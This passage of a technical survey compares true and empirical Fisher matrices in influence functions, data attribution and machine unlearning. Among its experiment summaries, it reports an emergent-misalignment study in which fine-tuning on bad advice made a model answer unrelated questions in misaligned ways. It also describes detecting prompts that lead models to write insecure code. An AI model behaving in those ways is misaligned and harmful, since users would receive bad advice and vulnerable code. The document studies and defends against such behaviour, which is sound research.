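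| Matrix | Damping | Score in group A | Score in group B | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True Fisher | 0 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Empirical Fisher | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Empirical Fisher | 0.025 | 0.67 | 1.90 | 0.35 |
| Empirical Fisher | 1 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.03 |

The true Fisher ranks the example from group B far higher, but the undamped empirical Fisher ranks the one from group A higher. We can check which is right because removing an example only changes an average. Without the example from group A, $\theta_A$ rises by $0.1/99$, or about 0.001, as the true Fisher predicts. The empirical Fisher predicts a rise of 0.1, which would bring the average up to the highest targets in the group.

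The error arises because the training gradient contains the residual and the empirical Fisher contains its square. Dividing the gradient by the empirical Fisher leaves the reciprocal of the residual, so the examples in a group get higher scores the better the model fits them.

Damping of 1 restores the correct order and nearly the correct ratio because it outweighs the curvature, leaving the score as little more than the product of the two gradients. This works here because both weights have the same true curvature, but it would lose useful information if the true curvatures differed. Damping of 0.025, about a tenth of the average empirical value, also restores the order, but the ratio is still 17 times too large.

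The same error affects the search for mislabelled data. An example's self-influence is how much the model's loss on that example changes when the example is removed from training, and a high value is a common warning sign of a wrong label. In the two-group model, the true Fisher gives a self-influence of 0.02 in group A and 2 in group B. The undamped empirical Fisher gives 2 for every example, so its values don't separate poorly fitted examples from well-fitted ones. It gives all examples the same value in any network whose training gradients are linearly independent, which requires at least as many weights as examples.

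### What do influence functions estimate?

The derivation assumes that the training loss has a single minimum and that training reached it. Neural networks usually violate both assumptions, so even the exact Hessian may not predict what retraining would do. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the mismatch into five parts:

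- **Warm start.** The formula describes retraining that starts from the finished weights, but retraining from scratch can end at a different minimum.
- **Proximity.** Damping acts as a penalty that holds the weights near their old values.
- **Non-convergence.** If training stopped early, retraining without an example also changes the model by training it for longer.
- **Linearisation.** The formula replaces the response to removal with a straight-line approximation.
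- **Solver error.** For large networks, programs only approximate the product of the inverse matrix and the gradient.

The first three parts accounted for most of the mismatch on every task that Bae and colleagues tried, from small regression networks to a two-layer transformer. They therefore proposed a different target for influence functions, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It gives the weights that minimise

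$$\frac1N\sum_{k} D_k\big(\theta,\hat\theta\big) \;-\; \epsilon\,\ell_n(\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\hat\theta$ now stands for the trained weights, whether or not they have converged, and $\epsilon$ is $1/N$. The first term penalises changes in the model's outputs on training example $k$. For softmax classification, $D_k$ is the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. The second term raises the loss on the example to be removed, and the third holds the weights near their old values. The PBRF thus describes how the model would change if it had to fit one example worse while keeping its other predictions as stable as possible.

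Bae and colleagues tested this on the MNIST digit images by removing 20 random training examples, one at a time. The table shows the correlation between the influence estimates and the measured changes in test loss:

| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from the finished weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
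| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Influence functions matched the PBRF well but actual retraining poorly. The rank correlations with the PBRF were sometimes lower, at 0.52 for LeNet and 0.76 for ResNet-20, which matters to an auditor who reads only the highest-ranked training examples.

The PBRF also helps decide which matrix to use. Expanding its first term to second order gives $\tfrac12\delta^\top F\delta$ for the usual losses, where $\delta$ is the change in the weights and $F$ is the true Fisher. Minimising the whole expression then gives the influence formula with $F+\lambda I$ in place of the Hessian. This matrix is computed without the observed labels, because the aim is to preserve the model's own predictions, whether or not they are right.

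Wiest's derivation for elastic weight consolidation showed that with the empirical Fisher, $\delta^\top\tilde F\delta$ is instead, to first order, the average squared change in the losses on the old examples. An influence score based on $\tilde F$ therefore estimates how the model would change if it had to keep each example's loss stable, rather than its predictions. In group A of the two-weight model, the losses have slopes of only 0.1, so a large change in $\theta_A$ gets only a small penalty. Someone might have a reason to want this estimate, but it is not what influence functions are usually said to provide.

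### Error bounds for the true Fisher

In *Influence Estimation in Statistical Models Using the Fisher Information Matrix*, Lev and Wilson (2026) replace the Hessian with the true Fisher, analyse the accuracy of the resulting influence estimates as the dataset grows, and compare them with Hessian-based estimates. An earlier version of their work, *The Approximate Fisher Influence Function* (2024), bounds the distance between the estimated weights and those that retraining without one example would produce.

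Two of the bound's three terms resemble known bounds for the Hessian and depend on the size of the removed example's gradient. The third comes from the difference between the Fisher and the Hessian, so it is zero for a model that is linear in its weights or fits every example perfectly.

The theory does not cover the empirical Fisher. Small residuals have the opposite effect there, because the inverse of the empirical Fisher grows without limit as the residuals shrink. Lev and Wilson note that many influence methods still use the empirical Fisher, which they say is known to underperform in several settings.

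Their proofs require a strongly convex loss, which curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Deep networks do not have such a loss, but the experiments included them too. On photographs of planes and cars, using the true Fisher or the Hessian gave the same most influential images for two networks, and the scores differed by less than 20% of the largest score. In a very wide network, Hessian-based estimates of test loss were unstable and often invalid, while Fisher-based estimates followed the real trend and took about half the computing time. The experiments did not include the empirical Fisher.

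### K-FAC and EK-FAC

The full Fisher is too large to store for a modern network, so large-scale influence functions approximate it layer by layer. The standard methods are K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) and its refinement, EK-FAC. They work as follows:

1. Replace the Hessian with the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix, which equals the true Fisher for the usual losses.
2. Drop all interactions between layers. This leaves one block of the matrix for each layer, and a program can invert each block separately.
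3. Split each block into two small factors. The gradient for a layer's weights is the product of the layer's input $a$ and the gradient $\delta$ of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The block is therefore the average of $(aa^\top)\otimes(\delta\delta^\top)$, where $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. K-FAC averages the two parts separately, giving $A\otimes S$ with $A=\mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$ and $S=\mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top]$.
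4. For EK-FAC, keep the directions from step 3 but measure the curvature along each one again, as the average squared gradient in that direction.
5. Add damping to the curvature values and invert them.

The third step greatly reduces memory use. A layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs has 589,824 weights, so its block has about 350 billion entries, while the two factors together have about 1.2 million.

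K-FAC's saving relies on the assumption that the inputs $a$ and output gradients $\delta$ are independent. Suppose each is 1 on half the examples and 0 on the rest. K-FAC estimates the curvature as $0.5\times0.5=0.25$, but the correct value is 0.5 if they are always 1 on the same examples and 0 if they are never 1 together. EK-FAC measures the product directly, so it gets both cases right. However, it cannot correct K-FAC's directions, so it still misses interactions between them.

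Language models need a further adjustment, because a sequence's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients. According to *Influence functions*, Grosse and colleagues computed $A$ and $S$ as if the tokens were independent, then used the summed gradients to correct the curvature values.

The labels affect only part of this calculation. $A$ depends only on the layer's inputs, so it is the same for the true and empirical Fisher. $S$ and the corrected curvature values contain loss gradients, which depend on whether the labels come from the model or the data. Grosse and colleagues sampled the labels from the model. Heo and colleagues also define EK-FAC with sampled labels and distinguish it from the empirical Fisher.

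Software often supports both sampled and observed labels. The documentation of curvlinops, a library for curvature matrices, describes K-FAC in terms of labels sampled from the model, but the code also lets users choose the observed labels or an exact average over all possible labels, which takes one backward pass through the network per label. *Influence Functions & Preconditioners*, a guide to the data attribution library Bergson, lists K-FAC and EK-FAC beside a plain second moment of gradients, and users can switch between these matrices by changing one setting. Readers therefore can't tell which labels a paper used if it names only "EK-FAC".

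Some influence methods need both the true Fisher and the empirical Fisher. A single training gradient for a model with eight billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes, so Heo and colleagues compress the gradients before storing them for later queries. They use the true Fisher as the curvature and the empirical Fisher, which is the second moment of the actual training gradients, to choose which directions to keep. Observed labels are correct for choosing directions because the stored gradients are computed from those labels. If the undamped empirical Fisher were also used as the curvature, the two matrices would cancel, and every direction the gradients occupy would seem equally worth keeping.

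### Which approximation does the most damage?

*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a more accurate curvature matrix gives better influence scores. The experiments used networks small enough that the exact Hessian could be computed. The networks were trained on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 × 8 pixels, and varied in depth, width and training time.

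They measured quality with the linear data-modelling score (LDS), which tests predictions about groups of examples. For each setting, they drew 100 random subsets, each containing half of the training data. They retrained the network on each subset with 50 different random seeds (5,000 retrainings per setting) and averaged the results to reduce the effect of chance. They predicted the effect of each subset by adding up the influence scores of individual examples. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and measured effects.

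More accurate matrices generally gave higher scores. The Hessian and the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix did best, followed by the version with separate layers, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. Hong and colleagues also measured the error of each matrix by multiplying training gradients by its inverse and then by the exact Hessian, which would return the original gradients if the matrix matched the Hessian. The table shows how much each step from the Hessian to K-FAC contributed to the total error and the total fall in LDS. The networks had eight layers and trained for 10, 100 or 1,000 passes through the data.

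| Step | Share of error (%): 10 / 100 / 1,000 passes | Share of fall in LDS (%): 10 / 100 / 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 3.5 / 2.6 / 0.04 | 71.6 / 19.4 / 5.2 |
| Dropping interactions between layers | 6.7 / 12.6 / 8.3 | 13.1 / 26.3 / 47.0 |
| Separate layers to EK-FAC | 29.6 / 26.8 / 50.7 | −2.3 / 30.4 / 8.7 |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60.2 / 58.1 / 41.0 | 17.6 / 24.0 / 39.2 |

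Hong and colleagues conclude that splitting the blocks into factors causes most of the loss in accuracy. This is true of the matrix error, since the last two rows account for at least 85% of it, but less so of the influence scores. After 10 passes, moving from the Hessian to the Gauss-Newton matrix caused under 4% of the error but 72% of the fall in LDS. After 1,000 passes, dropping the interactions between layers caused 8% of the error and 47% of the fall in LDS, although the methods' scores were close together by then, so the 47% is a share of a small difference.

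The ranking of training examples can stay almost the same despite a large error in the matrix, yet change because of a small error in an important direction. The size of the difference between the true and empirical Fisher therefore does not, on its own, show how many examples would change rank.

The experiment did not test the empirical Fisher. Because damping would have affected the matrices unequally, the experiment instead discarded every direction with a curvature below 0.0001. In well-trained networks, much of the empirical Fisher would probably fall below that cutoff. A fair test would have to adjust the cutoff to the scale of each matrix.

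### Nearly identical rankings in a language model

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared the two matrices in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, a study of how language models learn grammar. For 15 grammatical phenomena, they asked which sentences in a Wikipedia corpus lead a model to prefer the correct form, such as "those horses" over "that horses". Their five main models had 67 million parameters each. They computed influence with EK-FAC, using the empirical Fisher.

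In a preliminary comparison, they computed the scores with both matrices for one phenomenon, agreement between words such as "those" and the nouns that follow. They used a model published by another team, estimated each matrix from 8,192 sentences and ranked a sample of 500,000 sentences. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.998. Of the 60,000 sentences ranked highest with one matrix, 97% were also among the top 60,000 with the other. Unrelated rankings would have overlapped by about 12%.

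The most likely reason is calibration, since the model's next-token probabilities probably roughly matched its training text. The method may also have made the ranking less sensitive to the remaining differences. In their main runs, Dai and colleagues added damping equal to a tenth of each layer's average curvature. They also divided each score by the square root of the example's self-influence to keep sentences with large gradients from dominating.

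In the two-group example, the empirical Fisher without damping or normalisation makes the ratio between the groups' scores 100 times too large. Normalisation alone reduces this error to a factor of 10, but the groups are still in the wrong order. Adding damping of a tenth of the average curvature to each matrix reduces the error to a factor of about 4 and corrects the order.

Retraining gives separate evidence that empirical-Fisher scores can be useful. For each phenomenon, Dai and colleagues removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not directly contain it, then trained new models from scratch. For all 15 phenomena in all five models, accuracy on unseen test sentences fell further than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The median difference was about 12 percentage points. Removing sentences that merely shared words with the test material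 usually had little effect.

The damage was also specific to the phenomenon whose sentences were removed. Accuracy fell by a median of 11.4 points on that phenomenon, but by only 0.3 on others. The scores therefore identified sentences that mattered to a particular skill. But the retraining experiment used only empirical Fisher scores, so it can't show whether the true Fisher would have done better. It also tested large groups of sentences rather than individual ones.

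The two reported figures also don't measure agreement at the very top of the rankings, and an auditor investigating a worrying reply might read only the top 20 sentences. One figure covers the top 60,000 sentences, which made up 12% of the sample. The other is a rank correlation of 0.998, which with 500,000 sentences still allows a typical shift of about 9,000 places, although most of the large shifts were probably in the middle of the ranking, where many sentences have scores near zero.

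The comparison covered one small model and one grammatical phenomenon, in text that resembled the model's training data. If a chatbot has memorised some refusals but not others, the empirical Fisher could still exaggerate the influence of the memorised ones, as in the two-group example.

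## Can attribution work with gradient second moments alone?

Several popular attribution methods do not estimate curvature. They weight gradients by an average of gradient outer products (a second moment) or leave them unweighted. These methods can be good at finding training text related to a model's answer. There is weaker evidence that they predict how the model would behave if it had been trained without that text, although in some fine-tuning experiments they did almost as well as EK-FAC.

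### What each method inverts

The simplest method, gradient similarity, scores a training example by the inner product or cosine between its gradient and the query gradient. This is the influence formula with the identity matrix in place of the curvature matrix.

*TRAK* (2023) treats the model as linear in its weights. For a classifier, its output is the log-odds of the correct label, $\log\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}$, where $p_n$ is the probability the model gives that label. TRAK compresses the gradient of this output by random projection, which multiplies it by a random matrix to give a much shorter vector $\phi_n$ while roughly preserving inner products. If $\phi_q$ is the compressed gradient of the query's output, the score of training example $n$ is

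$$\phi_q^\top \Big(\sum_k \phi_k\phi_k^\top\Big)^{-1} \phi_n\,(1-p_n) ,$$

averaged over several models. The residual here is $1-p_n$, the size of the loss's derivative with respect to the log-odds. It appears once, outside the matrix, as it does in the ordinary influence formula. For a two-class model, the true Fisher would also weight each term in the sum by $p_k(1-p_k)$. TRAK leaves this weight out, so all examples count equally, as in the improved empirical Fisher of Wu and colleagues.

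*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) introduces TrackStar, which works with models of up to eight billion parameters and a corpus of 365 million passages. TrackStar compresses the full loss gradients, including the residuals, and averages their outer products, once over the training examples and once over the queries. It then multiplies every gradient by the inverse square root of a matrix that mixes the two averages, scales the result to length 1 and takes inner products. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues point out in *Under the Influence* (2026) that this matrix is a compressed empirical Fisher, because the gradients come from observed labels.

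*DataInf* (2023) is designed for low-rank fine-tuning, which trains only small matrices added to a frozen model. It starts from the damped empirical Fisher of each layer. Instead of inverting the average over examples, it inverts each example's matrix separately and averages the inverses, which have a simple formula:

$$\frac1N\sum_n \big(g_n g_n^\top+\lambda I\big)^{-1} = \frac1\lambda\Big(I-\frac1N\sum_n\frac{g_n g_n^\top}{\lambda+\lVert g_n\rVert^2}\Big) ,$$

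where $g_n$ is now the loss gradient of example $n$ and $\lambda$ the damping. The calculation needs only inner products between gradients, so it is very fast. But the average of the inverses is not the inverse of the average. Suppose all gradients have the same length, the damping is 1% of their squared length, and one direction holds 10% of the second moment. Relative to directions that hold none of it, the exact inverse shrinks this direction by a factor of 11, and DataInf shrinks it by only about 10%. Unless the gradients are concentrated in a few directions, DataInf's scores are therefore close to plain gradient similarity.

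The two-group model from the discussion of influence functions shows how these choices affect a ranking. It fits group A with residuals of 0.1 and group B with residuals of 1, and the correct score for an example in A is 0.02 times the score for one in B. Without compression, the methods give these ratios:

| Method | Residuals in the matrix | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity, inner product | No matrix | 0.02 |
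| TRAK's formula, adapted to squared error | None | 0.02 |
| DataInf, damping 0.025 | Squared, but mostly cancelled | 0.03 |
| Exact inverse of the empirical Fisher, damping 0.025 | Squared | 0.35 |
| TrackStar, without the query average or damping | Squared | 2 |

DataInf's approximate inverse gives a better result here than the exact inverse. When the damping is small, $\lVert g_n\rVert^2$ in the denominator nearly cancels the squared length of the gradient, so the residual nearly cancels too. TrackStar's ratio would be 0.2 even with the true Fisher, because scaling each gradient to length 1 discards the size of the training example's residual. The empirical Fisher raises the ratio by a further factor of 10, to 2, which reverses the order. Gradient similarity gets the right answer only because the two weights have the same true curvature.

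### Why whitening helps a search

TrackStar whitens gradients by multiplying them by the inverse square root of their second-moment matrix, so that their second moment is the same in every direction. This can improve a search for related text even if the matrix is a poor estimate of curvature.

Suppose that gradients have three uncorrelated components, for ordinary English, Poland and cooking. A query about the capital of Poland has the gradient (10, 1, 0), a text on Polish food has (10, 1, 2) and a text on baking has (10, 0, 1). Every text in the corpus has a large English component, so its second moment is 100. Few texts concern Poland or cooking, so the second moment is only 0.04 for each. The search then works as follows:

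1. Without whitening, the cosine with the query is 0.981 for the Polish text and 0.990 for the baking text. The baking text ranks higher because English dominates both comparisons.
2. Whitening divides each component by the square root of its second moment, which is 10 for English and 0.2 for the others.
3. The query becomes (1, 5, 0), the Polish text (1, 5, 10) and the baking text (1, 0, 5).
4. The cosines are now 0.45 for the Polish text and 0.04 for the baking text.

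Search engines similarly give rare words more weight than common ones. The calculation doesn't depend on how the model's weights would respond to retraining.

The average over queries has the same purpose. If all the queries have the form "The capital of X is Y", their gradients share a large component for the template. Adding the queries' second moment to the matrix shrinks that component, so the ranking depends on the names of the country and city instead. However, a training text's score then also depends on which other questions the auditor asks. The effect of removing the text from training cannot depend on those questions, so the score is hard to interpret as a prediction about retraining.

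### Three goals of attribution

A developer who wants to remove an unwanted behaviour needs to predict how the model would change if it were retrained without certain examples. The direct test is to retrain it. Someone checking where a model learned a fact may only want to find relevant examples, and the test is whether the top results contain the fact. A security team may want to detect anomalous inputs or training examples, which only requires scores that separate them from ordinary data.

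*DataInf* reports that its method identifies mislabelled data and retrieves influential examples, but acknowledges that it relied on proxies, including the assumption that examples have more influence on test items of their own class than on those of other classes. These tests assess how well the method finds relevant examples and detects anomalies. They do not directly compare its results with retraining, so success on them does not establish that the method can predict the effects of retraining.

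TrackStar shows the same split between goals. Sindlinger and colleagues note that BM25, a standard search formula that counts shared words and doesn't use the model, was better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact. A passage can state a fact without having taught it to the model, perhaps because the model had already learned it elsewhere.

### Finding text that taught a known skill

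Sindlinger and colleagues built a test in which they knew which text had taught the model a skill. They chose a grammatical pattern or a fact, removed every sentence containing it from the corpus, and trained one GPT-2-type model on the full corpus and another on the filtered one. They kept only the queries that the full model answered correctly and the filtered model did not. For each query, they ranked a sample of about five million training sentences by how much more each influenced the correct answer than an incorrect one. The score was the share of the top ten that came from the removed sentences.

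The grammatical patterns were reflexives ("The boy hurt himself", not "herself"), negative polarity items ("I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore"), quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars", not "all cars") and question word order ("Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?"). The scores for the largest model, trained on 5.6 billion tokens, were:

| Pattern | Queries | Gradient similarity (%) | TrackStar (%) | K-FAC (%) |
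|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | 354 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |
| Negative polarity items | 33 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| Quantifiers after "there" | 69 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Question word order | 191 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |

K-FAC, which targets the true Fisher, did best on all four. Gradient similarity scored more than twice as high as TrackStar on question word order, although Sindlinger and colleagues call it consistently the weakest method. TrackStar's averaging over queries may explain this result. If all the queries test the same grammatical pattern, the gradient component they share may represent that pattern, and TrackStar would then shrink the signal the search depends on.

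TrackStar did best on facts, and K-FAC came close. Fact queries share a template that carries little information about the answer, so the same step should help there. Every method scored low, at most 35% for a model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text and 26% for one trained on Wikipedia. For the Wikipedia model, only 19% of the sentences in K-FAC's top ten mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France, and 66% mentioned just one.

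Some of these misses may not be errors, because sentences like "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn reflexives without containing one. Many of the highly ranked sentences outside the removed set were of this kind. Other misses probably came from scaling gradients to equal length, which favours very short texts. For the Wikipedia model, 22% of the top results were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

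BM25 found the removed sentences every time for reflexives and matched the best attribution method on question word order, but did worse in the other cases. An auditor looking for a distinctive word may not need gradients.

The experiment does not show that labels from the model are better than observed labels, because K-FAC and TrackStar also differ in how they approximate the matrix, when they compress the gradients and whether they use the queries. In a supplementary test, K-FAC and EK-FAC agreed closely, with rank correlations of at least 0.97 when the rest of the calculation was the same. Switching from compressed training gradients to low-rank approximations of the query gradients, with the same kind of matrix, reduced the correlation to between 0.20 and 0.75, although that comparison used only 16 queries per pattern.

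### Predicting the effect of retraining

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, directly tested predictions of the effects of retraining. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times on different subsets and measured the linear data-modelling score (LDS) for 50 test passages. MAGIC calculates the effect of each example by differentiating through the entire training run, and SOURCE approximates this using a few saved checkpoints. EK-FAC and TrackStar use only the final model.

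| Method | LDS |
|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 |

TrackStar scored lower than EK-FAC, but Quirke and colleagues compressed TrackStar's gradients to 1,024 numbers per module and left EK-FAC's uncompressed. Compression could explain some or all of the difference. Either way, the difference is small compared with the gap between EK-FAC and MAGIC, so most of the error in TrackStar and EK-FAC came from something they share.

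The table has no row for gradient similarity. Heo and colleagues ran a similar GPT-2 experiment that included TracIn, which is based on inner products of gradients. EK-FAC predicted the results of retraining best among the methods that scale to large models. They also found that the more closely a method's top 20 examples matched EK-FAC's, the better it predicted those results, with a rank correlation of 0.95 across the configurations they tried. This favours estimating the true Fisher when the goal is to predict retraining, at least for GPT-2.

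The advantage was much smaller in a safety experiment. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. The researchers fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. They then removed 20% of the examples and retrained, with 12 combinations of starting weights and data order per condition.

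Removing a random 20% left the rate almost unchanged. Removing the examples that EK-FAC ranked as most influential lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential raised it to almost 55%. Across three datasets, the cosine between gradients did nearly as well as EK-FAC. Sindlinger and colleagues cite an earlier study from the same group, *Mitigating Emergent Misalignment with Data Attribution* (2025), as evidence that the two methods often match.

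Removing a fifth of the data is a coarse test, since two rankings can disagree about many individual examples and still select groups with similar effects. The scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the matrix, such as the random seed used in training. Paulo and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.75 to 0.85 between the scores from two training runs of the same model with different seeds. Switching between the true and empirical Fisher changed the scores far less in the grammar study by Dai and colleagues. The two studies used different models and data, but an auditor may gain more by averaging over several training runs than by changing the labels used to compute the matrix.

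Paulo and colleagues also ran an experiment that separated two of the goals. They mixed good and bad advice in equal parts and tested how well each method could tell them apart, measured by AUROC, the probability that a random bad example gets a higher score than a random good one. WildGuard, a classifier of harmful text, scored 0.9998, and EK-FAC scored 0.9171. Yet filtering by EK-FAC changed the retrained model's misalignment at least as much as filtering by WildGuard, so the examples that look most harmful are apparently not always the ones that do the most harm in training.

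Attribution can also fail at this goal whichever matrix it uses. An experiment described in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* used several methods, including EK-FAC and language-model judges, to choose data to remove. None beat random removal for most of the behaviours tested. One behaviour was telling users that their feelings are valid. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern", but removing 10% of the data did not make the behaviour less common. The influence may be spread across too many documents for filtering to work, in which case a better curvature estimate would not help.

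### A stable ranking from an inactive matrix

When retraining is too expensive, developers may check whether their influence scores are numerically stable. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* that an empirical Fisher can pass such checks while having almost no effect on the scores. They tried an empirical Fisher built from 32 examples as the curvature matrix for about 600 million weights of an image-and-text model.

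The program solved the equations accurately, and rankings based on separate sets of 32 examples had a rank correlation of 0.993. But multiplying the query gradient by the inverse matrix hardly changed its direction, with a cosine of 0.987 between the gradient before and after.

Outside the 32 directions that the example gradients span, the inverse only divides the query gradient by the damping constant. If the inverse completely removed the query gradient's component within those directions, a cosine of 0.987 would mean that this component made up only about 2.6% of the gradient's squared length. The rankings agreed because both were close to plain gradient similarity, whichever examples went into the matrix.

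More examples would have increased the matrix's coverage of the gradient only slowly. The examples' gradients were nearly at right angles to one another, with an average cosine of −0.002, so each new example mainly added a direction of its own. Doubling the number of examples increased the share of the gradient that the matrix covered by a factor of about 1.3.

The exact Hessian failed more visibly. The solver could not handle its negative curvature, and running the solver for 160 steps instead of 10 gave a completely different top ten. The generalised Gauss-Newton matrix has no negative curvature, but the solver still did not converge reliably. Yao and colleagues chose EK-FAC, whose layer-by-layer factors can cover many more directions than there are examples. In small models where they could compute the target matrix, EK-FAC agreed with it with a cosine of at least 0.997. They leave stronger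 validation against retraining to future work, so their results support EK-FAC as an approximation of curvature but do not show that its rankings predict retraining.

### Detecting suspicious prompts

A rough matrix may be enough if the scores only have to separate two groups. *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (Quinzan, Munir and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for batches of programming requests, some of which lead a model to write insecure code. The model answers each request, and the test calculates how far the model's weights would move if that answer counted for more in training. The idea is that insecure answers fit poorly with the model's normal training data and so require larger changes.

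Their matrix is a much simplified version of K-FAC, estimated from 100 code samples. It keeps only one of the two factors for each layer and does not correct the curvature values. It also scales each gradient to length 1 before averaging, so badly fitted samples do not dominate as they would in the ordinary empirical Fisher.

The program then compares the average score of the batch with that of a trusted set, using Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by its standard error. An error that multiplies every score by the same factor therefore cancels out. Quinzan and colleagues note that only an error related to whether a prompt is malicious could make the test unreliable. An auditor who ranks individual examples lacks this protection, because errors that differ between examples change their order.

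The experiments tested the method on three models with three to seven billion parameters. For requests about logins and access control, the AUROC for telling contaminated batches from clean ones was between 0.6 and 0.85 at the lowest share of malicious prompts, and close to 1 when malicious prompts made up 40% to 50% of the batch. For requests about cloud and network code, the AUROC peaked between 0.88 and 0.98. On clean batches, the false alarm rate stayed close to the chosen level.

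These results show that the complete procedure works, but not how much the matrix contributes. Quinzan and colleagues compared the procedure with three tools that look for known flaws in code, but not with the plain length of the gradient. If insecure answers simply have larger gradients, the identity matrix might have worked equally well. The test also applies to whole batches, so a security team cannot yet use it to identify which prompt caused the alarm.

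## Does unlearning edit the wrong weights?

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain examples. A company may need it to delete a customer's records, and a safety team may want to remove hazardous knowledge or a planted behaviour. The examples to remove are the forget set, and the remaining ones are the retain set. Several methods use a Fisher matrix to decide which weights to change. With the empirical Fisher, these methods can damage weights that matter for the retain set and miss weights that store memorised examples. Published experiments do not show how often this happens.

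Ideally, unlearning produces the same model as retraining without the forget set. In *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning*, Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues (2022) call a method exact if its models have the same distribution of outputs as retrained ones, and approximate otherwise. Some approximate methods have a certificate, a proof that limits how far the probability of any output can differ from its probability under retraining. Fisher methods for deep networks generally lack one, so the evidence that they work comes from experiments.

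### Adding noise where the retain set can tolerate it

A network can stop revealing data in its outputs while its weights still contain information about that data. To remove this information, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, add random noise to the weights. Their method, Fisher forgetting, replaces the weights $\theta$ with

$$\theta' = \theta + s\,F^{-1/4}\,n ,$$

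where $n$ is standard normal noise, $F$ is a Fisher matrix computed on the retain set and $s$ sets the strength. Weights that matter little to the retain set get the most noise. *Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty* (2022) explains the reasoning: if the trained model is already close to the retrained one, enough noise will hide the difference between them.

If a two-class model gives the right label a probability of 0.99 throughout the retain set, the empirical Fisher is 99 times smaller than the true one. The noise then has about 3.2 times the intended standard deviation and raises the retain loss about ten times as much as intended. A lower $s$ would correct this if the error were the same for every weight. If the error varies, weights that affect the most confident predictions get too much noise relative to the others. Weights that affect a few mislabelled retain examples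 get too little, and may keep information the noise was meant to erase.

In a supplement to the original paper, Golatkar (2020) reports that a power of −1/2 worked better than −1/4. This makes the choice of matrix matter more, because the same 99-fold error would multiply the damage by 99.

### Removing a record with a Newton step

Influence functions predict how the weights would move if training had left out an example. A Newton step, which divides a gradient by the curvature, makes that move directly. For one removed example with loss $\ell_n$, the step is

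$$\theta' = \theta + \tfrac1N H^{-1}\nabla\ell_n .$$

The empirical Fisher's errors therefore carry over to unlearning. In the two-group model from the discussion of influence functions, an undamped unlearning step for a well-fitted example would move that example's weight about 100 times too far.

*Certifiable Machine Unlearning for Linear Models* (2021) describes a version that computes the Fisher on the remaining data, takes the step, and then adds noise. Splitting a large deletion into several smaller steps gives a better model but takes longer.

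Gu, Sultana and colleagues (2024), in *Second-Order Information Matters*, adapt both ideas to language models with up to 2.7 billion parameters. Their Newton method, Fisher Removal, estimates the inverse Hessian with the inverse of an empirical Fisher. It keeps only diagonal blocks covering 48 weights each and builds them from up to 1,024 batch gradients. They warn that repeated use of Fisher Removal can noticeably reduce the model's accuracy, and offer a noise-based variant that changes the weights less. Taking steps that are too long where the model fits the retain set well would reduce accuracy, but so would a high unlearning rate.

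Damping could also make the choice of labels irrelevant here. The calculation starts from a multiple of the identity matrix, and Gu and colleagues suggest a multiple of 1 to keep the noise small. If the curvatures are far smaller than 1, the Newton step is nearly the same as gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set.

### Selective synaptic dampening

A third approach looks for weights that matter much more to the forget set than to the rest of the data. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, start from a crude version that deletes every weight with non-zero importance on the forget set. This would destroy the model, because most weights have some importance for both sets. Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) adds a threshold $\alpha$ and shrinks the selected weights instead of deleting them:

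1. Compute the importance $F_{D,i}$ of each weight $i$ on the full training set, and store it.
2. When a deletion request arrives, compute the importance $F_{f,i}$ on the forget set.
3. Select every weight for which $F_{f,i} > \alpha F_{D,i}$.
4. Multiply each selected weight by $\beta_i = \min\big(c\,F_{D,i}/F_{f,i},\,1\big)$, where $c$ is the dampening constant.

With a threshold of 10 and a dampening constant of 1, a weight 25 times as important on the forget set keeps 4% of its value, and a weight 9 times as important does not change. The method needs no retraining, and the developer can discard the training data after the first step. In Foster and colleagues' tests, it worked better than Fisher forgetting and ran 50 to 250 times faster.

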